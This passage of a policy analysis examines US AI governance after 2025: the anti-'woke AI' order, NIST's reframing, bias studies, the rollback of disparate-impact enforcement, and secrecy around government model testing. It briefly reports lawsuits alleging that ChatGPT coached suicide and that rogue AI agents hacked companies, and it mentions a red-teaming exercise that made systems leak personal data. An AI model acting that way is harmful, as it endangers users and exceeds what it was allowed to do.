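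Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, has more practical force because it governs what agencies buy. It tells them to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, be historically accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the supplier pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

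Trump condemned DEI, which he defined broadly enough to include discriminating by race or sex, distorting facts about race or sex, and using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which researchers use to explain discrimination.

He also wrote that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". That is the language of securitization, but nothing else about the order resembles a security measure. A president can set purchasing terms without an emergency, and he told his budget office to make exceptions for national security systems. Such exceptions are common in federal technology rules, but if officials had believed that ideological answers endangered the country, they would have had the most reason to apply the rule to those systems.

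According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), White House AI advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan designed the order. Their grievance began in 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator showed Black and Asian men as America's founding fathers. Google apologized and said it had overcorrected for diversity. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), an NPR story, quotes Trump telling an AI summit that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

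AI scholars told NPR there was no proof that any major chatbot had a deliberate liberal slant. NPR noted that few right-wing commentators had responded when Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic tirades that month. Days later, xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. An article in Lawfare concluded that the administration officially cared about ideological bias but had shown little concern about the biases already in language models.

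### Is research on bias ideological?

Smith argues that calling research on fairness "ideological" is itself a political stance. To show that the subject is scientific, she describes an experiment in which she and her Berkeley colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English, including African American and Indian English. Its answers to the other varieties were worse than its answers to standard American and British English, by 9% on comprehension, 15% on condescension, 19% on stereotyping and 25% on demeaning content. A person who has to use a chatbot to apply for public benefits would get poorer service for writing in one of those other varieties, which is a defect whether or not one accepts a theory of systemic racism.

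In another study, Smith and her co-workers asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts. Only 16% of the pictures included women, who hold 43.9% of those jobs in the United States. The EFF gave similar examples in August 2025. Men appeared in over 90% of AI-generated images of judges, though 34% of real judges are women. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, gave darker skin to 80% of the prisoners it drew, though people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. The EFF concludes that biased models are worse models. They are also worse by the standard of accuracy that Trump demands, because their pictures misrepresent the facts.

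A developer makes a political choice when it decides what to do about such results. It could match the pictures to the real workforce, show men and women in equal numbers or leave the model alone, and no measurement can settle which is right. A remedy for bias can also produce falsehoods, as it did in Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers. But the consortium's first agreement had asked members to identify bias, which is a matter of measurement, so Smith has the stronger argument about the deletion of "AI fairness".

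The EFF objects to the order because officials would be using government contracts to influence which services everyone else can get. It accepts that the US Constitution lets the government limit its own purchases to services that reflect its views. But companies adapt their products to win federal money, and the changes often reach ordinary users. The EFF therefore expected developers to abandon work on reducing bias, with the worst results where agencies use models to make decisions about people's freedom, housing or health care.

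The order gives companies more room than the EFF acknowledged. A supplier can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model), its specifications or its evaluations, so it could correct for bias and explain how it does so. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, told NPR that companies might make separate "anti-woke" versions for the government, which would leave the public's versions unaffected. He also called the requirements "very nebulous". A supplier that cannot tell what the rule forbids, and that would bear the costs of a cancelled contract, may well cut its work on bias to be safe.

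A former official who spoke to Route Fifty saw a contradiction between Trump's order, which called for truthful models, and the plan, which told NIST to delete references to misinformation and climate change. The official argued that if developers responded by removing material on these subjects from their training data, they would "almost certainly introduce biases". The plan does not tell developers to do that, so the argument depends on how they interpret the plan.

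### Bias research for intelligence analysts

On May 29, 2026, NIST relaunched the consortium as the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "Safety" from its name, and announced six task groups. One drafts testing standards, another looks for gaps in the science of evaluation, and a third designs templates for documenting data and models. A fourth will help build tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. These could include discrimination, though NIST does not mention it. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

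The remaining group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Its goal is "confident, effective use of large language models for intelligence analysis".

These are sensible things to study before an analyst relies on a chatbot, but they are very different from whether a model treats job or loan applicants fairly. The White House wanted the word "misinformation" removed from NIST's guide for everyone else, yet misinformation is an acceptable subject when the user works in intelligence. BENGAL is therefore the best American evidence for the critics' charge about remits. The only one of the six groups with "bias" in its title serves the intelligence community, and NIST lists no equivalent for consumers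 or workers.

The relaunch as a whole focused less on security than BENGAL does. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST lists security as one of the consortium's six areas of focus, along with measurement, standards, innovation, investment and "economically beneficial adoption". NIST also says that much of the earlier work will continue. NIST (2026) cited a 2020 law on AI research, Trump's January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan as authority for the change, but did not cite a national security directive.

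### Deregulation, diversity politics or security?

An episode from before Trump's return shows how hard these motives can be to separate. In October 2024, researchers at a security conference in Virginia spent two days attacking a language model and other AI systems in an exercise for NIST. WIRED reported that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. NIST never published the finished study. As The Decoder recounts, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration.

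Unnamed sources told WIRED that officials were avoiding topics connected with diversity, or that their attention had moved to the danger that AI might help people make weapons. The second explanation would be a small example of what critics of the security turn allege, with concern about weapons displacing work on privacy and misinformation. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, so the new administration may not have been the only obstacle. Trump's officials evidently accepted red teaming itself, because they called for the same kind of exercise in their plan nine months later.

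The evidence is clearer for the changes made after January 2025. A desire to deregulate explains much of Lutnick's statement: his attack on regulation, the voluntary agreements and the instruction to resist foreign rules. It does not explain the "woke AI" order, which gives companies another rule to follow, on the politics of their chatbots. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, approved of the plan's light regulation but worried that the order was government overreach and could undo much of the plan's benefit. A commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, likened the policy to top-down censorship.

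Hostility to diversity policy fits the edits much better. It explains why NIST replaced "AI fairness" with "ideological bias", why the instruction about the risk framework appears under free speech, and why Trump wrote the order. Critics at the time said much the same. Neither Smith nor the EFF blamed national security, and the ACLU accused the administration of pushing "a political agenda" at the expense of protection from biased AI. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive on ideological bias was beginning to reach scientists at NIST, which has long guarded its apolitical reputation.

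Under Biden, the institute studied weapons and cyberattacks while the consortium's agreement encouraged members to look for discrimination, so a government can treat AI as a security matter without giving up on fairness. A president opposed to DEI would probably have removed "AI fairness" even if nobody in Washington had worried about AI-assisted weapons.

Work may still have been more likely to survive if it concerned security. Scientists who feared for their budgets had good reason to emphasize subjects the White House liked, and research on chemical weapons was less politically risky than research on bias. An unnamed researcher told WIRED that many people in AI had cozied up to Republicans to keep "a seat at the table" on AI safety. If that happened inside NIST too, the emphasis on security partly resulted from the hostility to bias research. The evidence for this is thin so far, mainly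 that accusation and Biderman's remark about what the institute had to do to survive.

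## Does a focus on security crowd out everyday harms?

Many critics argue that alarm about weapons, hackers and runaway systems pushes discrimination, unsafe products and bad working conditions out of politics altogether. This is a broader complaint than that AISI or NIST dropped a subject. Crowding out could happen because people who hear about extraordinary dangers worry less about ordinary ones, or because governments move money and experts from everyday harms to security. Opponents of regulation might also use national security to defeat rules that would have protected consumers and workers.

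Experiments have found little sign that a focus on security makes people worry less about everyday harms, and there is hardly any evidence that it has drawn funding away from work on them. Companies and politicians do use security as an argument against regulation. But the American agencies that have retreated furthest from fighting discrimination, in hiring and lending, gave other reasons.

### Public attention

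In 2023 the dispute was about extinction rather than national security. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that AI was already causing real harm and that talk of the end of humanity was hype. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, notes that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. The critics therefore had some reason to fear it would take up politicians' time.

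People who dismissed extinction risk did not always want more work on bias. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks the Lords listed included cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. AISI kept or took on several of these subjects when it dropped bias.

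*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into three claims that a critic has to show: that an effect such as a boom in AI investment exists, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it draws effort away from present harms. The paper argues that a simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

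Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim as it applies to the public. The political scientists, both at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

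The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings, in points. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
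| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points in May suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. But half the May participants were British, and the June experiment included no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain. In June, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its findings, because the experiments found no consistent effect but did not prove that there is none.

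These results don't show how governments behave. A participant can give every danger a high score, but a minister who spends more on weapons experts has less to spend on something else. The headlines were also about extinction rather than China or crime. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the findings with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

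If politicians followed public concern, they would probably do more about everyday harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that concern rises when the messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization.

### Budgets and staff

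To show that security work took money from work on everyday harms, a critic would have to find a budget in which security spending grew at the expense of the other work. AISI's published figures are not detailed enough to show this.

In the United States, separate agencies handle everyday harms and AI security. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws against discrimination at work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees lenders and is funded by the Federal Reserve rather than through Congress's annual budget. Money saved at either agency does not automatically go to the Commerce Department's AI centre.

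The EEOC has lost expertise. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the agency eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, the people it needs to prove unintentional discrimination by hiring software. But the administration's cost-cutters also targeted NIST and its AI institute for cuts in early 2025, so they do not seem to have cut work on discrimination to pay for testing AI for weapons risks.

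Security work could still crowd out work on everyday harms more slowly, because few people can test frontier models. If governments mostly offer them jobs on weapons and hacking, fewer will learn to look for discrimination. Showing this would require tracking what these specialists work on over several years.

### National security as an argument against rules

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes in detail how security arguments block regulation. He calls the belief behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters assume that whichever country builds the most advanced AI first will gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Because rules slow developers down, they think every rule helps those rivals. They conclude that moving a month faster does more for national security than preventing any of the dangers the rules address, and that the government should wait to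 regulate until it is safely ahead.

Officials who accept that the country's survival is at stake stop weighing the costs and benefits of a particular rule. Ordinarily, a legislature that thought an audit of hiring software was too expensive could choose a cheaper audit or a later deadline. To these officials, such a compromise looks reckless, and leniency becomes what Abiri calls "the only patriotic option".

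Companies have made the argument in their own interest. In March 2025, when the White House sought ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned that state rules could damage economic competitiveness and national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri finds a narrower version in China, where in 2023 regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept security assessments and strict content rules.

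Abiri argues that the reasoning fails even if national security is all that matters. It requires a lasting lead, and AI leads have been short. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity. Users' preferences are a poor measure of military advantage, though, and a lead of a few months might be enough for a disabling cyberattack. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a short lead brought decisive benefits.

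He also disputes that rules cause much delay. Britain's financial regulator cut approval times by 40% for firms in its "sandbox", a scheme for testing products under supervision. After Congress reformed American drug approvals from 1992 onwards, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Both examples show that governments can make regulation faster, but neither compares a regulated system with an unregulated one. He also cites Baidu's chatbot, which waited about six months for a security assessment. This shows that China has real rules, but it also supports his opponents, because that is a long delay if leads last only months.

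Finally, Abiri denies that an unregulated race makes a country safer. He expects it to bring more cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda soon, and easier access to biological weapons later. If AI ever matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, he expects an irreversible loss of control. He also argues that rivals would soon get the same capabilities through leaks, published research and scientists who change jobs.

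This is a good answer to someone who cares only about security, but it does little to address everyday harms. A government could accept all of it, keep testing AI systems for biological weapons risks, and still repeal a law against biased hiring software. Anyone who wants to keep that law has to argue that fairness at work deserves protection even when it does nothing for national security.

Some evidence suggests that the China argument changes minds. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece from before the 2024 election, reports the technology investor Marc Andreessen's claim that policymakers in Washington moved from favouring regulation to wanting American companies to win once he brought up China. Meta had spent over $85 million on a campaign through a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".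 However, Andreessen is not a neutral witness, and companies also used ordinary economic arguments when they fought an AI safety bill in California.

Despite this argument, Congress did not pass the moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump instead used an executive order to direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to issue a policy on state laws that make developers alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorted a model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. It said Colorado appeared to be coercing companies into doing this, and argued that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

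The Trump administration targeted Colorado for banning "algorithmic discrimination", AI output that might lead to decisions disfavouring people. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed its original rules. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence".

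Here the FTC, a consumer agency, cited the race for AI leadership while attacking a state's protection against discrimination, much as Abiri describes. But its legal case was about ideology and accuracy, as in Trump's order against "woke AI", and did not depend on Ferguson's mention of dominance. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to go back to protecting consumers.

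### Who protects consumers and job applicants now?

The FTC has not abandoned that work. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI initiatives under Ferguson mostly dealt with companies that allegedly exaggerated what their AI could do. In September 2025, the FTC also ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

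The EEOC and the CFPB have retreated further by giving up on "disparate impact". This legal doctrine holds that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, such as women or Black people, without good reason. The doctrine matters a great deal for AI. A hiring program, for example, might learn from a company's past employees to mark down anyone with a career gap, and so reject more women than men. Because nobody at the company intended this, there would be no written evidence of intent, and only statistics would reveal the discrimination.

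In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. A month later, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026), the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims. In September it told its field offices to close their remaining investigations of such claims by the end of the month. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its guidelines on how employers select staff rested on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The office argued that the doctrine pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan, pointing to biases in the AI tools that employers increasingly use.

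The CFPB followed in April 2026 with a rule on lending. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will bring discrimination claims only where it has evidence of intent, such as emails. Consumer advocates had warned that this would make discrimination much harder to prove as lenders rely more on AI. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under a separate housing law, so Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects in credit cards, car finance and personal loans.

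Officials justified all of this on grounds other than national security. Trump called disparate impact "wholly inconsistent" with the Constitution, and Carrier Management (2025) reports that his order also treated it as an undue burden on business. Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, presented the lending rule as part of the campaign against DEI. These were the clearest federal retreats from protecting people against biased software, and they would very likely have happened without the security turn.

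Employers and lenders still have legal duties. The EEOC has taken down its AI guidance, and National Law Review (2026) found two of its AI pages gone in March 2026. But Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* reminds employers that federal employment laws still apply to AI tools. The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, so employees can still bring disparate-impact cases. New York and New Jersey expanded their own disparate-impact doctrines in December 2025. Bringing a case is still difficult for a rejected applicant, who sees only one rejection, whereas a federal investigator could demand the records of everyone who applied.

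State attorneys general have been more active on consumer harm. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, as Florida had done in June. They accuse the company of endangering teenagers and misleading the public about safety, and allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, so concern about consumer harm from AI is not confined to the president's opponents.

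The complaints also cite both everyday and extreme dangers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states blame OpenAI for rogue models that hacked into other companies, and that Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". For these officials, alarm about runaway AI became another reason to enforce consumer law. But the suits are about what a chatbot tells its users and what rogue agents do, so they don't help someone who was denied a loan by a program. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

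### Labour

The security turn took no worker protections away from the British and American safety institutes, because neither ever had a remit over labour. DSIT's 2023 priorities for AISI left out jobs and working conditions, and AISI's later productivity study gave it no say in how employers treat their staff. In the United States, Biden told the Labor Department, not the new institute, to advise employers on AI and workers' well-being.

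Workers lost more at the agencies that do deal with employment. In December 2024 the EEOC published a fact sheet on workplace wearables, devices such as watches and helmets that can track a worker's movements or heart rate. The EEOC has since withdrawn the fact sheet, Seyfarth reports, along with a 2022 guide to complying with disability law when using AI tools. The Labor Department has also withdrawn its AI guidance or marked it as possibly out of date.

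Employers use software not only to monitor workers but also to assign shifts, set the pace of work and recommend discipline. In an October 2022 memo, Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, argued that such systems could stop workers from organizing and urged the board to restrict them. Her acting successor, William Cowen, rescinded the memo in February 2025 along with many of her other policies. The change of party in the White House explains his decision better than any concern about security.

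Data labellers, who tag the text and images used to train models, had little protection even before AI policy turned to security. Many work for contractors abroad. TIME reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. US employment regulators have little authority over wages there, and neither safety institute was looking into labellers' pay.

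Regulators also have little power over job loss. American employers can generally replace staff with software if they don't discriminate or break a contract, though larger ones must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Hoes and Gilardi found that people considered job losses among the most pressing risks. The public was already worried about job loss, and the government already had few powers over it, before either country renamed its institute.

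### The European Union and its exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both everyday and extreme dangers. Most credit scoring counts as high-risk, as does software for hiring, promoting, dismissing, monitoring or assigning tasks to staff. Suppliers of these systems must manage the risks and make human oversight possible, and employers must tell workers before using one on them. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A separate directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, lets only a human suspend or close a platform worker's account.

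These protections have met resistance too, but mostly on commercial grounds. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It cited missing technical standards and the burden on business.

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The Act does not apply to a program that an intelligence agency uses to pick out suspects, although its high-risk rules could apply to similar software used by the police. A supermarket that monitors its cashiers to prevent theft can't claim the exemption, because shop theft is not a national security matter. A company that sells one system to both an army and ordinary employers must comply with the Act for its civilian customers.

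The exemption also predates the security turn. The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only military systems, and the member governments added defence and national security to their version in 2022. They relied on the EU's founding treaties, which leave national security to each country. But the Act does not define "national security", so how well it protects people subject to a security agency's software depends on how broadly their government interprets the term.

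## Has government testing of AI become more secret?

US government testing of AI has become more secret since June 2026. Officials have classified a new test of models' hacking abilities, stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations and refused to release even the rules for reviewing new models. Security is a good reason to classify the test, but a weaker reason for the other two decisions. Testing had never been very open, though, so the public has lost less than it might seem.

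### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns defending computer systems against hackers, but section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a way to examine powerful models before their release.

The process begins with a benchmark, a standard set of tests officials use to compare models. Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the NSA, the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Critics of the order take this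 to mean that the director also decides whether a particular model meets that threshold.

A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The aim is to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company, for example, might use the model to find its own weaknesses before criminals have an equally capable one.

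All of this is voluntary, and Trump wrote that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But the disclaimer covers only that section. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against two of Anthropic's models. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), public access to both ended worldwide within ninety minutes. One of them returned at first only for "trusted partners" chosen by government agencies. The department lifted all the controls on June 30. A company considering refusing a voluntary review would have reason to wonder what else officials might do in response.

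The review could still miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out or officials define covered models too narrowly. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not meet the order's definition.

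Trump classified the benchmark but not the voluntary framework, which sets the rules for how companies and the government deal with each other. He did not require anyone to publish the framework, so officials could choose whether to release it.

### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

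The Journal connected the instruction to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It also described a fight within the administration, so rivalry may have mattered as much as security. The order was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while some officials complained that it gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but that doesn't explain why one of them had to stop publishing.

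By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but published fewer reports than that. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without providing for public transparency. NIST had also left its study of attacks on AI systems unpublished in the last months of Biden's presidency. CAISI published reports by choice, and officials could stop it from doing so without a new law or an emergency.

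Some of the reports were still useful. On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter, released as Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he pointed to its published work on security vulnerabilities in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also thought open findings helped private researchers build better tests.

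Budd, who does not oppose the security turn, praised the NSA's expertise and warned that foreign states could steal or sabotage American technology. He argues that publication serves national security, and his argument is especially persuasive for Chinese models that anyone can download. Attackers can already test those models themselves, so they learn little from an American report, but a small company without its own testers can learn a lot.

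Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Some of the centre's work has still become public. In October the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, but that publication did not reveal how the leading models scored in the government's own evaluations.

Britain's AISI might have filled some of the gap, because it tests many of the same models and publishes some of its findings. But it needs the companies' consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

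### Rules that only some companies can read

On August 3 the White House said that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the finished version with staff from selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials would share the details only with participating companies. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the participants.

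Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. People briefed on the meetings said that the framework covers closed models (those that developers do not release for download) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Various officials take part in the review, so no single agency is responsible for it.

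The public learned of the choice to leave out open models only because somebody talked to a reporter. That choice affects everyone, because attackers can download open models too. There are arguments on both sides, including that no review can recall a model once people have copies.

The secrecy also worried people in the industry. Semafor reported concerns that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

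Protect Democracy, the advocacy group that has criticized the framework, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on August 7 for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms on which they take part, the criteria for early access and the legal authority for the whole programme. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July with little more than a press release. It sued four agencies on September 1.

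In its complaint, Protect Democracy argues that secret rules prevent the ordinary checks on government from working. Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and a company that officials leave off the partner list can't find out why. The group adds that favouritism would be hard to detect, which matters because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable. It also asked the court to move quickly, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and officials could apply the rules several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

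The White House science office responded quickly, handing over 132 pages in mid-September, but nearly all of them were redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30 the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

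The government found 30 records on its AI framework, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order from May, the only record the government cited on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI labs naming the partners cleared for early access to a model.

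The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security, which applies to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with a White House official's reported remark in August that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the framework afterwards, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

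The government's reason for withholding the partners' names was partly commercial. It said the names came from confidential customer lists, which the national cyber director's office had received for national security purposes. Protecting confidential business information is an ordinary ground for refusing a request, and it would apply equally to a review unrelated to security.

### What consortium members may say

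In late July 2026, NIST also restricted what members of its AI consortium could say about it in public. The new agreement allows one prepared statement, which describes the consortium's purpose and says that NIST does not endorse products. "Any further public statements should not be made," NIST wrote in its guidance, and promised "appropriate action" against members who made them. Members may repost news about NIST's AI work only if NIST published it first, and they must send drafts of opinion articles to NIST for clearance.

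A standards agency has good reason to stop companies from using its name to sell software, and the prepared statement partly addresses this, but a rule against implying endorsement would have been enough. Taken literally, NIST's guidance would also stop a university researcher from saying that the consortium was neglecting discrimination or that one of its tests was bad. The consortium's members include many of the people best placed to notice such problems.

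NIST did not mention national security when it explained these rules. The rules are better evidence of an agency trying to control its public image than of the security turn, although both leave outsiders less informed.

### Who do the testers answer to?

When outsiders can't check test results, they have to rely more on the people who ran the test. In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press story about the centre, by then called CAISSI. Two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or bury findings that embarrassed the technology industry.

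The story does not describe a case in which this has happened. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it could use. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

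An informal arrangement is worrying partly because nobody can tell what it permits. If a law gave the White House a right to see reports before release, Congress could limit that right, and readers would know to take it into account. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

The centre's lack of independence and its failure to publish make each other worse. An evaluator under political pressure can defend itself by publishing its methods, because other scientists will notice if the conclusions don't follow. If it publishes nothing, it has no way to show that it is honest, even if it is.

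### The comparison with drugs and cars

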